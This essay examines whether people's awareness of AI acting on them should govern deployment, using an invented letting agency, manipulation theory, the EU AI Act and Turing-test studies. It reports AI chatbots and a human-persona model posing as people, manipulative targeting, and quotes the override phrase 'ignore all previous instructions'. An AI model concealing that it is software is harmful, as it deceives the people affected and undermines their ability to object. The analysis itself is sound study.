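# Whether people know an AI is acting on them, as a test for deploying it

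## What does it mean for an AI to act on someone who does not know?

Organisations use AI systems to write to people, choose between them and watch them, often without their knowledge. An *affected person* is anyone whose choices, opportunities, privacy or property the system's action affects, whether or not they use the system. For example, a job applicant is an affected person if a program sorts her CV. If an affected person does not know at the time that an AI is acting on them, the action is a *hidden AI action*. Companies, regulators and courts then have to decide whether this lack of knowledge should affect whether the system may be used, and on what terms.

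Such a system usually has a *provider* and a *deployer*, terms taken from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses it under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that deciding to use the system, and for what purpose, is enough to make someone a deployer, even if they do not control the technology.

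Hidden AI action takes three main forms, which differ in how much the person can notice. In a hidden conversation, an AI writes or speaks to someone who takes it for a human. That person has the messages and can wonder about them. In a hidden decision, the person sees only the outcome. A decision about someone is an *automated decision* if software makes it or materially influences it, even when an employee signs the letter. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank employee who decides a loan application based on an AI's credit assessment. The customer sees only the employee, but the paper warns that employees in that position may simply rubber-stamp what the computer proposes. In hidden observation, an AI gathers or analyses what people do, say or look like, which may give them nothing to notice.

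European law draws a similar distinction. The AI Act imposes a duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI. The European Commission interprets this duty as excluding systems that only collect data, such as face recognition at a door, and back-office tools that advise staff. Separate duties, which have their own limits, cover some of these systems.

### An invented letting agency

A hypothetical letting agency operates in a city where forty people apply for every flat. An applicant emails about one and within a minute gets a reply from Claire Dawson, Lettings Negotiator. Claire is a language model, a program that composes text. The agency chose the name and job title, and instructed the model never to mention that it is software. When the applicant sends in her form, a ranking program scores it against the other thirty-nine, and staff telephone the top five. A page on the agency's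 website states that it may use automated tools, including AI, to process applications, but the applicant has never opened that page. A screening program also reads her public social media posts, along with posts in which friends mention her, and passes a risk rating to the ranking program. The agency has not told anyone outside about the screening or tried to hide it, and the subject has never come up.

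Similar cases have occurred with products already on the market. A reporter arrived for an apartment viewing, asked for "Grace P", the leasing agent who had emailed, and learned at the front desk that Grace was the AI assistant, according to an SFGate report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Now Helps Manage 16% of America's Apartments*. A 2024 New York Times report, archived by the AI Incident Database, includes a similar account from Minna Song, whose company sells a chatbot called Elise. She said tenants had asked to see Elise, invited it for coffee and dropped off gift cards for it. Song has a commercial interest in telling this story, but it is consistent with what happened with Grace.

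*Adapting to data-hungry PropTech* (Maalsen, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) counted 57 property-technology products for renting in Australia in early 2025. Income and the completeness of the application form can both affect the scores that guide selection. Przhedetsky's *Mediating access* describes application platforms that collect social media activity and behavioural data and evaluate applicants by algorithm. A Canadian product goes as far as the invented agency's screening. *Watch This Space*, an article by the advocacy group OpenMedia, cites marketing material that offers to scan seven years of an applicant's social media, including other people's posts, and generate risk scores. Such marketing is evidence of what landlords can buy, but not of how many buy it.

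An *AI agent*, a system that takes actions to carry out a person's instructions, can combine all three forms. Suppose the agency replaces its separate programs with one agent and tells it to fill the flat by Friday. The agent looks applicants up online, decides which to pursue, writes to them as Claire, and emails one applicant's previous landlord for a reference. That landlord is now an affected person too, despite not having applied for anything, and the agency may not have foreseen the email. The European Commission acknowledges that a provider cannot always know in advance when an agent will interact with other people, so it wants agents designed to disclose that they are AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

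### Four things a person may or may not know

The applicant may know some of these things but not others: that an AI is involved, that it is acting on her now, what it does, whom it acts for, and how to object.

Evidence on whether people notice an AI's presence is often indirect. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (2026) found that only a small share of app reviews mentioned AI, and inferred that most users do not notice it. Reviews cannot quite establish that, since a reviewer may notice the AI without mentioning it. Sophia Maalsen, who led the Australian research on renting, says more cautiously in the University of Sydney's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026) that applicants may be unaware that PropTech is vetting them.

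A person can know that such systems exist without realizing that she has just dealt with one. The European Commission makes this point against providers who want to treat an AI's presence as obvious. An applicant may have read about chatbots that handle rental inquiries and still think that a chatbot named Claire is a person.

People can know that an AI is acting on them without knowing what it does or for whom. One of the European Commission's model notices is a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room, informing visitors that the system captures their faces to assign them to an age group. Visitors who read it know that an AI is acting on them now, but not why anyone wants their age group, because the AI Act leaves the reasons to data protection law. People especially need to know whom an AI agent is acting for, and the Commission expects an agent to disclose this as well as the fact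 that it is an AI.

Researchers call the ability to object *contestability*. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it as giving the person information that can serve as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. How uncertain the model was about her case would qualify, even though it doesn't explain the decision. But the information is only a basis for the demand, and it won't help her unless the law or the deployer's own procedures require someone to respond. In conversation, objecting can be as simple as asking for a person, as one renter wants to do in Bisaha (2026), *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*. The applicant who writes to Claire wouldn't think to ask, because she believes Claire is a person.

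| | Is an AI involved at all? | Is it acting on her now? | What does it do, and for whom? | How can she object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing as Claire | She believes not | She believes not | She knows that someone answers questions for the agency | She could ask for a human, but sees no need |
| Ranking | She could learn it from the website, but has not | She does not know | She knows the agency will choose, not that a score comes first or what goes into it | She does not know that there is a score to challenge |
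| Social media screening | She does not know | She does not know | She does not know | She does not know |

A person can lack the knowledge in one column and still have it in the others. An applicant dealing with Claire understands the task and whom it serves fairly well, and is wrong only about what is performing it. She may also know how to complain to a letting agency but never complain about a ranking she does not suspect.

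### Not knowing why, and not knowing at all

Much research on opaque AI deals with a related problem, *explainability*, which *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) describes as providing information about a system's logic, core parameters and specific purposes. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) classifies the obstacles by who lacks knowledge of the system. Opacity is "shallow" when the affected person does not know what the system does but the institution could find out. Müller's example is a bank that tells its customer "the system has decided" and keeps the reasons to itself. Opacity is of the standard "black box" kind when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when they could not possibly know.

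Suppose a bank uses the same model to refuse loans to two people, Ahmed and Ruth. Ahmed's letter says that an automated system declined his application. Ruth's is signed by the branch manager and doesn't mention the system. Ahmed doesn't know why he was refused, but he knows there is a system to ask about, so he benefits if an engineer makes the model easier to explain. Ruth may ask the manager for reasons, but she won't ask what data the model used about her or whether anyone checked its output. Even a flawless tool for explaining the model's decisions wouldn't help her, because she wouldn't know to ask for it.

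Both complaints appear in the Australian research. Maalsen told the University of Sydney that applicants may not know about the vetting, and that agencies and platforms rarely disclose the criteria or how they calculate the scores. Publishing the formula would show applicants who have heard of the scoring how it works, but the others still wouldn't know they were being scored.

Even for Ahmed, an explanation may not give him grounds to object. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that a common kind of explanation, advice on what to change to be approved next time, assumes the refusal was correct. Someone who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs evidence that should change the bank's decision by the bank's own standards, and banks have little incentive to provide it.

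### Concealment, silence and notice

Claire is a case of *deliberate concealment*, because the agency has set Claire up so that applicants will not find out. The social media screening is hidden because nobody has mentioned it. The applicant is equally ignorant of both, but the agency's conduct differs, and the ignorance about Claire will probably last longer, since a direct question to the staff might reveal the screening. British law on covert surveillance applies a similar test, namely whether the watcher acts in a way calculated to keep the subject unaware.

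Outsiders find it harder to tell whether a company is staying silent or deceiving people. Forney's Findings' *Despite unclear accountability rules housing providers implement AI leasing agents*, an article in one journalist's newsletter, reports that the American housing company Bozzuto uses a chatbot called Ivy Lane, which has an email address at each of dozens of properties around Washington, and that the company has never publicly acknowledged it. Failing to announce a chatbot is silence, but giving it a plausible human name and a staff-style email address is partly like falsely saying it is a person. But the name is also the street address of the company's headquarters, which looks more like an office joke than a plan to deceive. Some rules avoid this problem by ignoring intent. The European Commission's test for deep fakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video, is whether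 the content would falsely appear authentic, whatever the deployer intended.

Deployers can also benefit from not telling users about an AI, even if they never decide to deceive anyone. The reviews studied in *The AI Invisibility Effect* suggest that dissatisfaction is concentrated among users who notice the AI and criticise it, while unobtrusive AI can have a neutral or even positive effect on satisfaction. A company that watches its ratings therefore has little reason to disclose the AI.

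People can be told in several ways. The line on the agency's website is a *general notice*, a public statement that AI may be in use, addressed to nobody in particular. An email telling the applicant that a program will score her form would be an *individual notice*. Such a notice is *disclosure* if it reaches her before or during the scoring, and *notice after the fact* if it reaches her later. General notices vary in quality. For chatbots, the European Commission rejects a line such as "Services on this website use AI" as too unspecific, and it does not accept disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions. The exhibition sign is also a general notice, but it passes because each visitor sees it at the door and it states what the system does.

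A deployer can notify people that an AI is acting on them without making them aware of it. Under the European Commission's reading, information that people can easily overlook in normal use does not count as clear, and even a prominent label can go unnoticed because of "banner blindness", the habit of looking past messages that appear everywhere. People can also find out without a notice, as the reporter who asked for Grace did. Checking whether the agency sent an email is far less work for an inspector than finding out what forty applicants took in, so a rule that aims at awareness will in practice mostly test whether deployers sent notices.

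### Awareness as a deployment criterion

A *deployment criterion* is a factor that decides whether someone may use a system and under what conditions. One is capability, since a program that can infer personality from a few posts calls for more care than one that adds up rent. Another is field of use, since a mistaken score does more harm in housing or policing than in film recommendations. Awareness would be a further factor, and it can vary while those two stay fixed. *Tenant Profiling using social media* (Property118, 2016), a post on a landlords' forum, described software from Tenant Assured that read prospective tenants' social media to assess five personality traits, but only with their express consent. If someone ran that software on the same accounts without asking, supposing the posts were public, its capability and field of use would stay the same, but the tenant's knowledge would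 change.

Whether people know an AI is acting on them therefore depends more on how a system is used than on the product itself. A provider can make an AI harder to hide, for instance by building a chatbot that tells users it is a chatbot, but whether the letting agency's ranking program is hidden depends on what the agency tells its applicants.

The AI Act already gives limited weight to whether people know an AI is acting on them. The European Commission explains that the Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories, one of which covers systems that pose transparency risks. This classification creates a duty to inform people, but fulfilling that duty does not make an otherwise unlawful use lawful. In one case, the Act sets conditions for concealment. An AI that helps investigate crime may converse with people without identifying itself, provided that a law authorises this and includes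 safeguards for those people's rights.

A strict criterion would forbid the agency to give its chatbot a human name. A milder one would allow the social media screening if a senior manager approved it, the agency kept records, and applicants were told afterwards. Whether either is worth having depends on whether not knowing is itself harmful, and there is a serious case for judging systems without considering whether people know about them. Maalsen and colleagues suggest limiting the use of social media data in scoring rental applications, a limit that would apply whether or not an agency told applicants about the screening. Telling an applicant about the screening would not make it more accurate if her old posts are a poor guide to whether she will pay the rent.

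## Is not knowing a risk in itself?

Anyone who wants awareness to count in deployment decisions has to show that not knowing causes harm beyond anything the system would do anyway. The four main arguments are that hidden influence bypasses a person's judgment, that practices depending on secrecy are probably unjust, that people cannot contest what they do not know about, and that a deployer's mistakes are harder to catch when the people best placed to spot them are unaware of the system. These arguments rest on different facts and cover different systems, so one can be wrong even if another is right.

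### Influence that bypasses judgment

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They count an influence as hidden if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. They accept that manipulation can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, roughly the ability to act for reasons one recognises as one's own.

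The argument is that a person can judge an influence only if she knows about it. If a seller argues with her, she can weigh the arguments and ask what the seller stands to gain. Even a robber with a gun leaves her judgment intact, because she understands why she is handing over her purse. Hidden influence affects her decision without her considering it, so she acts for someone else's reasons and mistakes them for her own. This can happen even when the outcome suits her. Suppose the letting agency works out from an applicant's browsing that she gives in when she is tired, and has Claire, its chatbot, send her offers at midnight. She may end up with a flat she likes at a fair rent, but the agency chose that hour because her judgment was at its weakest.

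It matters which part of an influence is hidden. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) borrows the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between an influence's content and the intent behind it. A film that flashes pictures of cancerous lungs for a millisecond hides both. Smokers can see a picture on a cigarette packet and guess why it is there. When a tobacco company pays social media influencers to put cigarettes in their posts, the content is visible but the intent is hidden. Cohen thinks hidden intent is what makes an influence manipulative.

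By that standard, much of what Claire does is not manipulation. If Claire tells an applicant that the deposit is five weeks' rent, the applicant is wrong about who wrote the message but understands its purpose, and her mistake does not affect her decision. It would affect her decision if she told Claire about her debts because she thought a sympathetic employee might support her application.

The argument about hidden influence also has a limited scope. It is a reason to worry about systems that talk to people or arrange what they see, but most hidden decisions and hidden observation need a different argument. The agency's ranking program, for example, influences the staff who decide whom to telephone, but not the applicant's choices. The same is true of the social media screening.

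Within that range the influence can be substantial. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which adverts matched to Facebook users' predicted personalities led to 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, although other researchers have questioned its methods. The paper also cites a 2014 study in which changing the order of the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, and a large proportion of the participants did not notice. In both cases people could see the adverts or search results, but missed how they had been chosen or ordered.

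Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that manipulation need not be hidden. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is too dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels her trip. In another, a marketing expert named Zaire sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows precisely how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk adds that hidden influence is not always manipulative, since a patient may be unaware of what a nurse does during an operation, and the nurse is not manipulating anyone.

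Defenders of the hidden-influence view can answer that the daughter knows what her father is doing and can weigh it. If she could not resist, he coerced her; otherwise, she gave in to a bad reason. This answer preserves the definition, but it fits Zaire's case badly. Nobody forced her to do anything, and it seems odd to say that the adverts merely offered her a poor argument.

Klenk's other objections do not depend on examples. If manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's flattery stops being manipulation when the customer sees through it, even though the salesman has behaved the same way. This is partly a matter of words, because Susser and his co-authors can call the flattery a failed attempt at manipulation. Klenk's practical worry is harder to dismiss. A government that thinks exposure ends manipulation will be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.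 A deployer could exploit the same idea by putting up a notice and treating whatever follows as the customer's responsibility.

Klenk argues that someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do something and do not care whether their method reveals to that person any reasons for doing it. He first called this carelessness, but later, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, preferred "indifference" because many manipulators plan with great care. The midnight offers are manipulative on this account too, and would remain so even if the agency announced its timing policy. Disclosure therefore removes the wrong if it lies in hiding the influence, but not if it lies in the agency's indifference to whether people are shown reasons. Experiments are needed to find out how much disclosure weakens an influence in practice, and Bermúdez and colleagues note that nudges can still work on people who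 know about them.

### Practices that depend on secrecy

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the actor is following, is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test is hypothetical, so nobody has to announce anything, and negative, so a maxim that passes may still be unjust. One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour because the neighbour's land divides its own. If the large state published that rule, the small states would unite against it, so the plan can succeed only in secret.

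Later versions put more weight on whether the actor could justify the practice. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein endorse a principle they credit to John Rawls, that a government should not choose a policy it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) similarly tests a lie by whether the liar could justify it to reasonable people. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), the philosopher Brad Hooker argues that moral rules themselves must be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's behaviour to others.

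Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right. An occasional lie may do more good than harm, but if everyone accepted such lies as legitimate, the general feeling against lying would weaken. The benefit depends on few people knowing about the exception, so Sidgwick added that the doctrine itself should be kept fairly secret.

Claire does badly on Kant's test. The agency's maxim is something like "give the chatbot a person's name so that applicants will not ask for a person", and if the agency published it, applicants would ask for a person. The social media screening may fail too, since applicants who knew about it could tidy up their accounts. But some surprise police raids also fail the test without being unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an operation against a local mafia, which would catch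 nobody if the police announced the date.

Stating the maxim more generally would let the police pass the test, but it would let the agency pass too. The police can publish the rule that they may raid suspects without warning, and the agency can write on its website that "we use any lawful information that helps us choose reliable tenants", which sounds harmless and covers the screening. Kant did not say how general a maxim should be, so a deployer can usually find a wording that passes.

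According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Luban suggested a better repair. If publicity would defeat a plan, that is a sign of injustice only when the people whose actions would defeat it have grounds that are at least partly morally justifiable. Applicants who want a human because a human could make an exception for them have such grounds, but a mafioso who leaves town before the raid does not. An applicant who deletes old posts might be hiding a history of unpaid rent or protecting a friend's privacy. The test cannot replace the judgment about which it is, because someone has to make that judgment before the test gives a result.

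Kant's publicity test also favours the powerful. Kant noted that a ruler with irresistible force can openly threaten rebels with death, because making the threat public does not weaken it. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims can pass. An agency with forty applicants for every flat is in a mildly similar position. It could announce the screening and most people would still apply, because they need somewhere to live.

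Publicity tests are therefore best at detecting deliberate concealment, where a scheme depends on people not knowing. They reveal much less when people simply haven't been told, as with the agency, which never decided to hide its screening and might lose little by mentioning it. Even in Claire's case, the secrecy is mainly evidence that applicants would object and might be right to. Luban did see a practical use for actual disclosure, since officials who expect their policies to be made public are more likely to make ones that could withstand it.

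### No complaint without knowledge

To contest a decision, a person has to know about it, have some reason to think it was wrong, and find somebody who must respond. Ruth, the bank customer whose refusal letter doesn't mention the automated system, doesn't know the system was involved, so she can't contest its part in the refusal. Her bank might have an excellent appeals procedure for automated decisions, but she would have no reason to use it.

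This claim does not depend on the system being bad. Even if the model is right about 99 customers in 100, the hundredth has an interest in being able to say that it is wrong about them.

The argument assumes that she is entitled to some answer. A landlord who chooses among forty suitable applicants may have no duty to explain why one of them came second. Then knowing about the ranking gives her nothing to contest, unless it was based on false information about her or was unlawfully discriminatory. She may still want to know, but that is a different argument, closer to the one about autonomy.

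When a person doesn't know about a decision, somebody else can sometimes contest it for her. Under freedom of information laws, an authority may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. The requester cannot easily challenge a refusal that reveals so little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats a rule allowing such refusals as compatible with publicity, provided that the public can debate the legitimate grounds for them and procedural checks are in place. A judge or an ombudsman who can see the file could provide such a check. The deployer or the state has to supply this kind of substitute for the person affected, and hidden systems often have none.

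When people find out also matters. If the agency wrongly deducts £50 from a deposit, the tenant can recover it whether she finds out in January or March. If it wrongly ranks her last for a flat, she may find out only after another tenant has moved in. She won't get that flat, though she can still have the record corrected before she applies elsewhere.

### How many mistakes before someone notices?

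A complaint can also help people other than the person who makes it. If the agency learns from one applicant that its program wrongly matched her with an evicted tenant of the same name, it can fix the fault before the next applicant is affected. When people do not know a program is acting on them, the agency loses many of these reports and has to find the faults itself.

A hypothetical calculation can illustrate the size of this effect. Let *d* be the probability that someone catches a given wrong action. If *d* is the same for every wrong action and each catch is independent of the others, the probability that the first catch comes at the *n*th wrong action is (1 − *d*)^(*n* − 1) × *d*. The expected number of wrong actions, up to and including the first one caught, is 1/*d*.

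| Invented case | Chance of catching a wrong action | Expected number up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| Open action: 10% of wronged people complain | 0.1 | 10 |
| Hidden action: random audit of 0.5% of cases | 0.005 | 200 |
| Hidden action: random audit of 10% of cases | 0.1 | 10 |
| Open action: 5% of wronged people recognise the error, and 10% of those complain | 0.005 | 200 |

Suppose the agency handles 10,000 applications a year and scores 2% of them wrongly, which makes 200 mistakes. If it is open about the scoring, about 20 wronged applicants complain. If it hides the scoring and audits 0.5% of cases, it checks 50 files and finds one mistake on average. To find 20, it would have to check 1,000 files. With the smaller audit, there is a 37% chance that the agency catches none of the 200 mistakes.

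These figures assume that errors are independent, but software errors often are not. A program may treat every double-barrelled surname as a missing record, so a single complaint can expose the whole fault. But the fault may affect people who rarely complain, such as recent immigrants anxious about their status. If only 1% of them speak up, the expected number rises to 100 even though the system is open.

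The calculation also treats complaints as reliable. In the example, 9,800 applicants received correct scores, and many of them did not get a flat. If 5% of the 9,800 complained, the agency would receive 490 mistaken complaints alongside the 20 justified ones, and a busy office might stop reading them. Audits can be unreliable too. An auditor who misses half the errors in the files doubles the expected number from 200 to 400. But auditors, unlike applicants, can compare forty files side by side.

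Some applicants will also complain about the outcome without knowing that software was involved. If 1% of the wronged applicants do so, and the agency rechecks the score each time, the expected number in the hidden case falls from 200 to about 67. The gap between open and hidden action is still large, but smaller than in the original figures.

The most important assumption is that people can recognise an error. A tenant will spot a record of an eviction that never happened, but an applicant whom the program ranked sixth when she should have been fifth cannot tell that it made a mistake. In the last row of the table, only one wronged person in twenty recognises the error, and openness performs no better than the small audit of hidden action. An open agency could also run that audit, which would bring the expected number down to about 100. If nobody can recognise the errors, telling people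 does not help to catch them, and only the audit can. Telling an applicant only that a program has scored her application is therefore much less useful for catching errors than listing the facts the program relied on.

### Is hiddenness only a stand-in for something worse?

Klenk writes that the covertness of digital influence is "not per se a problem". A similar objection applies to using awareness as a test for deploying AI. People may dislike hidden systems because many of them are used for important decisions or by companies with bad intentions. Once a regulator has dealt with the stakes and the intentions, the fact that a system is hidden may be no further reason for concern.

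Spam filters, the standard example, sort a great deal of email without anyone watching, and hardly anybody feels wronged. Cohen contrasts them with programs that sort CVs, which the EU's AI Act treats far more strictly. Both can work unseen, so the Act must treat them differently for some other reason.

Two cases in the paper by Bermúdez and colleagues strengthen the objection. In the first, researchers passed information about energy use to drivers through vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. This appeared to make them drive more economically, including those who reported not being aware of the vibrations. The second is a hypothetical the European Commission gave when it proposed the Act, in which an inaudible sound in a lorry's cab pushes the driver to keep going for longer than is safe. The drivers are equally unaware in both cases, but nearly everyone would judge the cases differently.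 Intent also matters, and a driver who had agreed to the vibrations would know their purpose even if she never felt one.

We can test whether hiddenness is merely a proxy for the stakes or intentions by holding both fixed and varying only what people know. The error calculation does this by keeping the agency's program, error rate and decent motives the same, and the expected number of mistakes still rises from 10 to 200 when people don't know about the program. So hiddenness has an effect of its own where affected people can recognise errors.

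But how much that effect matters depends on the stakes. If each mistake does harm *s*, the expected harm up to the first catch is *s*/*d*. The extra 190 mistakes cost £19 if each is a ten-penny nuisance, and £95,000 if each costs someone £500. Hiddenness works more like a multiplier than a fixed penalty, so a sensible person can ignore it in a spam filter and still worry about it in a letting agency. Spam filters are also less hidden from recipients than they seem, because recipients can open the junk folder. Senders can't, so an applicant whose enquiry lands in the agency's junk folder may lose the flat without ever learning why.

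The objection is stronger against the publicity tests, which treat secrecy as evidence of a bad plan. A regulator that already knows what the agency intended learns little more from the secrecy. In practice, regulators seldom know this at the outset, and secrecy may be more useful to them as a rough sign because they can check for it, whereas they can't check the motive.

An opposite objection is that people can also suffer from surveillance they know all about, sometimes because they know. This was part of the nineteenth-century debate over the secret ballot. John Stuart Mill wanted people to vote openly so that they would answer to their fellow citizens. Jeremy Bentham thought secrecy generally suitable in elections, because publicity can expose a voter to interests opposed to the public's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar concern about freedom of information. Civil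 servants who know that citizens may read their documents may behave better, or they may stop writing things down.

An applicant who learns that the agency reads her posts may stop writing about her union or her illness, and so may her friends. If the agency had screened her secretly, it would have judged her by those posts, but she would not have been deterred from writing them. Knowing about the screening lets her avoid both harms if she can go to another agency, but if every agency in the city screens, she mainly learns to be careful what she says. The value of knowing therefore depends on whether people have a good way to protect themselves.

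### What the EU prohibits

Under the AI Act, whether people know about a system matters, but less than what is at stake. Systems that pose a transparency risk, such as chatbots, come with a duty to inform people. The much heavier duties on high-risk systems, which include human oversight and record-keeping, depend mainly on what the system is for. They apply to a CV-sorting program even if the applicants know about it.

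Article 5(1)(a) goes further and bans some forms of influence outright. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only "subliminal techniques" that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. In the usual scientific sense, a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to notice. Bermúdez and colleagues pointed out that such effects are weak, tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and seem able to trigger only actions that the person already intended. Cohen objected that the proposal targeted hidden content, whereas the growing danger from AI is its ability to find and exploit individuals' weaknesses.

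The Act as adopted in 2024 meets part of this criticism. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". But such a technique breaks the ban only if it has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

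A technique does not strictly have to be hidden for the Act to ban it, either. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, also mention techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. On this point the Act is closer to Klenk than to those who define manipulation as hidden influence. Zaire's baby adverts would not fall outside the ban merely because she understands them, though they probably would for lack of significant harm.

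Claire's false identity is deceptive, but the ban does not apply if Claire answers questions accurately and the applicant makes the same decision she would have made anyway. The duty to tell her that she is dealing with an AI is separate. The ban might well apply if Claire invented a rival bidder and the applicant panicked, signed a lease she could not afford and fell into serious debt. The ban does not cover the ranking program, no matter how carefully the agency hides it, because the program changes what happens to the applicant without distorting her decisions.

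## Can people tell, and will the AI say so if asked?

Failing to disclose an AI would matter less if people could recognise it from its writing or voice, or find out by asking it. Both require a conversation, so neither is possible when a program only ranks or watches someone. Experiments suggest that even in conversation, people often guess wrong, and that a chatbot's answer depends heavily on instructions they never see.

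### Guessing from the conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and tries to pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 users of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each judge chatted with both partners at once on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

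The researchers mainly tested GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. A short prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. A longer prompt also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the short prompt, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

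| AI and prompt | Judges chose the AI as the human (all games) | Undergraduates | Prolific users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, short prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human 73% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed against. This doesn't mean that 73% of people would miss it in ordinary life, because each judge had to label exactly one partner as human. Every wrong verdict also labelled a real person as a machine. If a letting agency's customers relied on their instincts, some would accuse its human staff of being chatbots.

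Much of the models' success came from the persona. With only the short prompt, judges identified the real person in more than 60% of games against either of the two main models. The researchers had chosen this persona and these models after testing five prompts and seven models, so the 73% comes from a setup picked to deceive well.

An applicant writing to Claire, the letting agency's chatbot, is in some ways worse placed than the judges to recognize an AI. Unlike the applicant, the judges knew that one of their two partners was an AI, and they could compare it with a person answering at the same moment. But the applicant may have longer than five minutes, and a mistake on the third day could reveal that Claire is an AI.

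She is also unlikely to use the methods that worked. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, and asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. They did best when they wrote something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people would write that to a letting agent who might be human. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often weren't consistently more accurate either, although the groups may have been too small to show a modest effect.

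The evidence on longer texts and on voices is less direct. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026), a paper led by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that people can no longer reliably identify AI-generated text even when they know it may be present. Besides the Turing test, it cites a 2024 study in which experienced academic reviewers struggled to tell human-written abstracts from ones written by ChatGPT. Abstracts are easy to imitate because they are short and follow a set pattern, so the result probably applies to an email confirming a viewing but may not apply to a long personal letter.

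Synthetic speech has reportedly become so good that the usual listening tests no longer reveal much. High quality ratings suggest that a robotic tone is no longer a dependable clue that a voice is synthetic, though they don't prove that listeners take the voice for human. Newer systems can also listen and speak at the same time, which brings them closer to the rhythm of a real conversation. Someone on the telephone has no screen where a label could appear, and detecting synthetic speech during a live call remains an open technical problem.

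### The case for an honest answer on request

People who can't tell whether they're talking to an AI might still ask. Gausen and colleagues propose that a conversational AI should state plainly that it is an AI whenever a user directly asks, and that providers should build this behaviour into the model itself. They call this "disclosure by design".

The proposal separates what a system is from the role it plays. "Are you a human?" is a question about identity, so the model must answer it truthfully. "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a woman?" are questions about a role, so the model may stay in character. It may also stay in character when asked about its childhood, since the question only implies that it had one. If a user interrupts a game to check that she is still talking to an AI, the model must break character and confirm that she is.

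This rule leaves a gap. An applicant who asks Claire how long she has worked at the agency hasn't asked an identity question, so the rule wouldn't require Claire to mention being software. If Claire answered "six years", the applicant would be more certain that Claire was a person, and less likely to ask whether she was.

The argument for the proposal is mainly that the alternatives are weak. A deployer can leave a label off a website, and users can overlook one that is there. People can use watermarks and similar tools for tracing AI content only if they know the tools exist and how to read the results, and these tools are better suited to checking a recording afterwards than to a live call. An answer given in the conversation needs no extra equipment. It also suits people who talk to fictional characters for pleasure, because they can ask whether they are talking to an AI when they want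 to know and otherwise enjoy the story without reminders.

Gausen and colleagues considered a simpler method, a standard phrase such as "AI alert" that would make any AI system identify itself. They rejected it because inexperienced users wouldn't know the phrase, providers around the world might not agree on an English phrase, and an attacker would know which words to train a model to ignore.

They accept that disclosure on request can't help someone who never thinks to ask. Their example is a kidnapping scam where criminals clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the crying child is an AI. Someone who gets a single email from an AI agent, such as a previous landlord asked for a tenant's reference, also has little reason to ask.

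They reply that the rule would still make deception harder, because a fraudster would have to risk being asked or find a technical way to suppress the answer. They add that public campaigns could teach people to ask. How much protection the rule gives depends on how hard the answer is to suppress.

### Twenty ways of asking

Gausen and colleagues tested six models by text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Thinking, DeepSeek Chat V3-0324, and Hume's voice system, EVI. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI with spoken questions.

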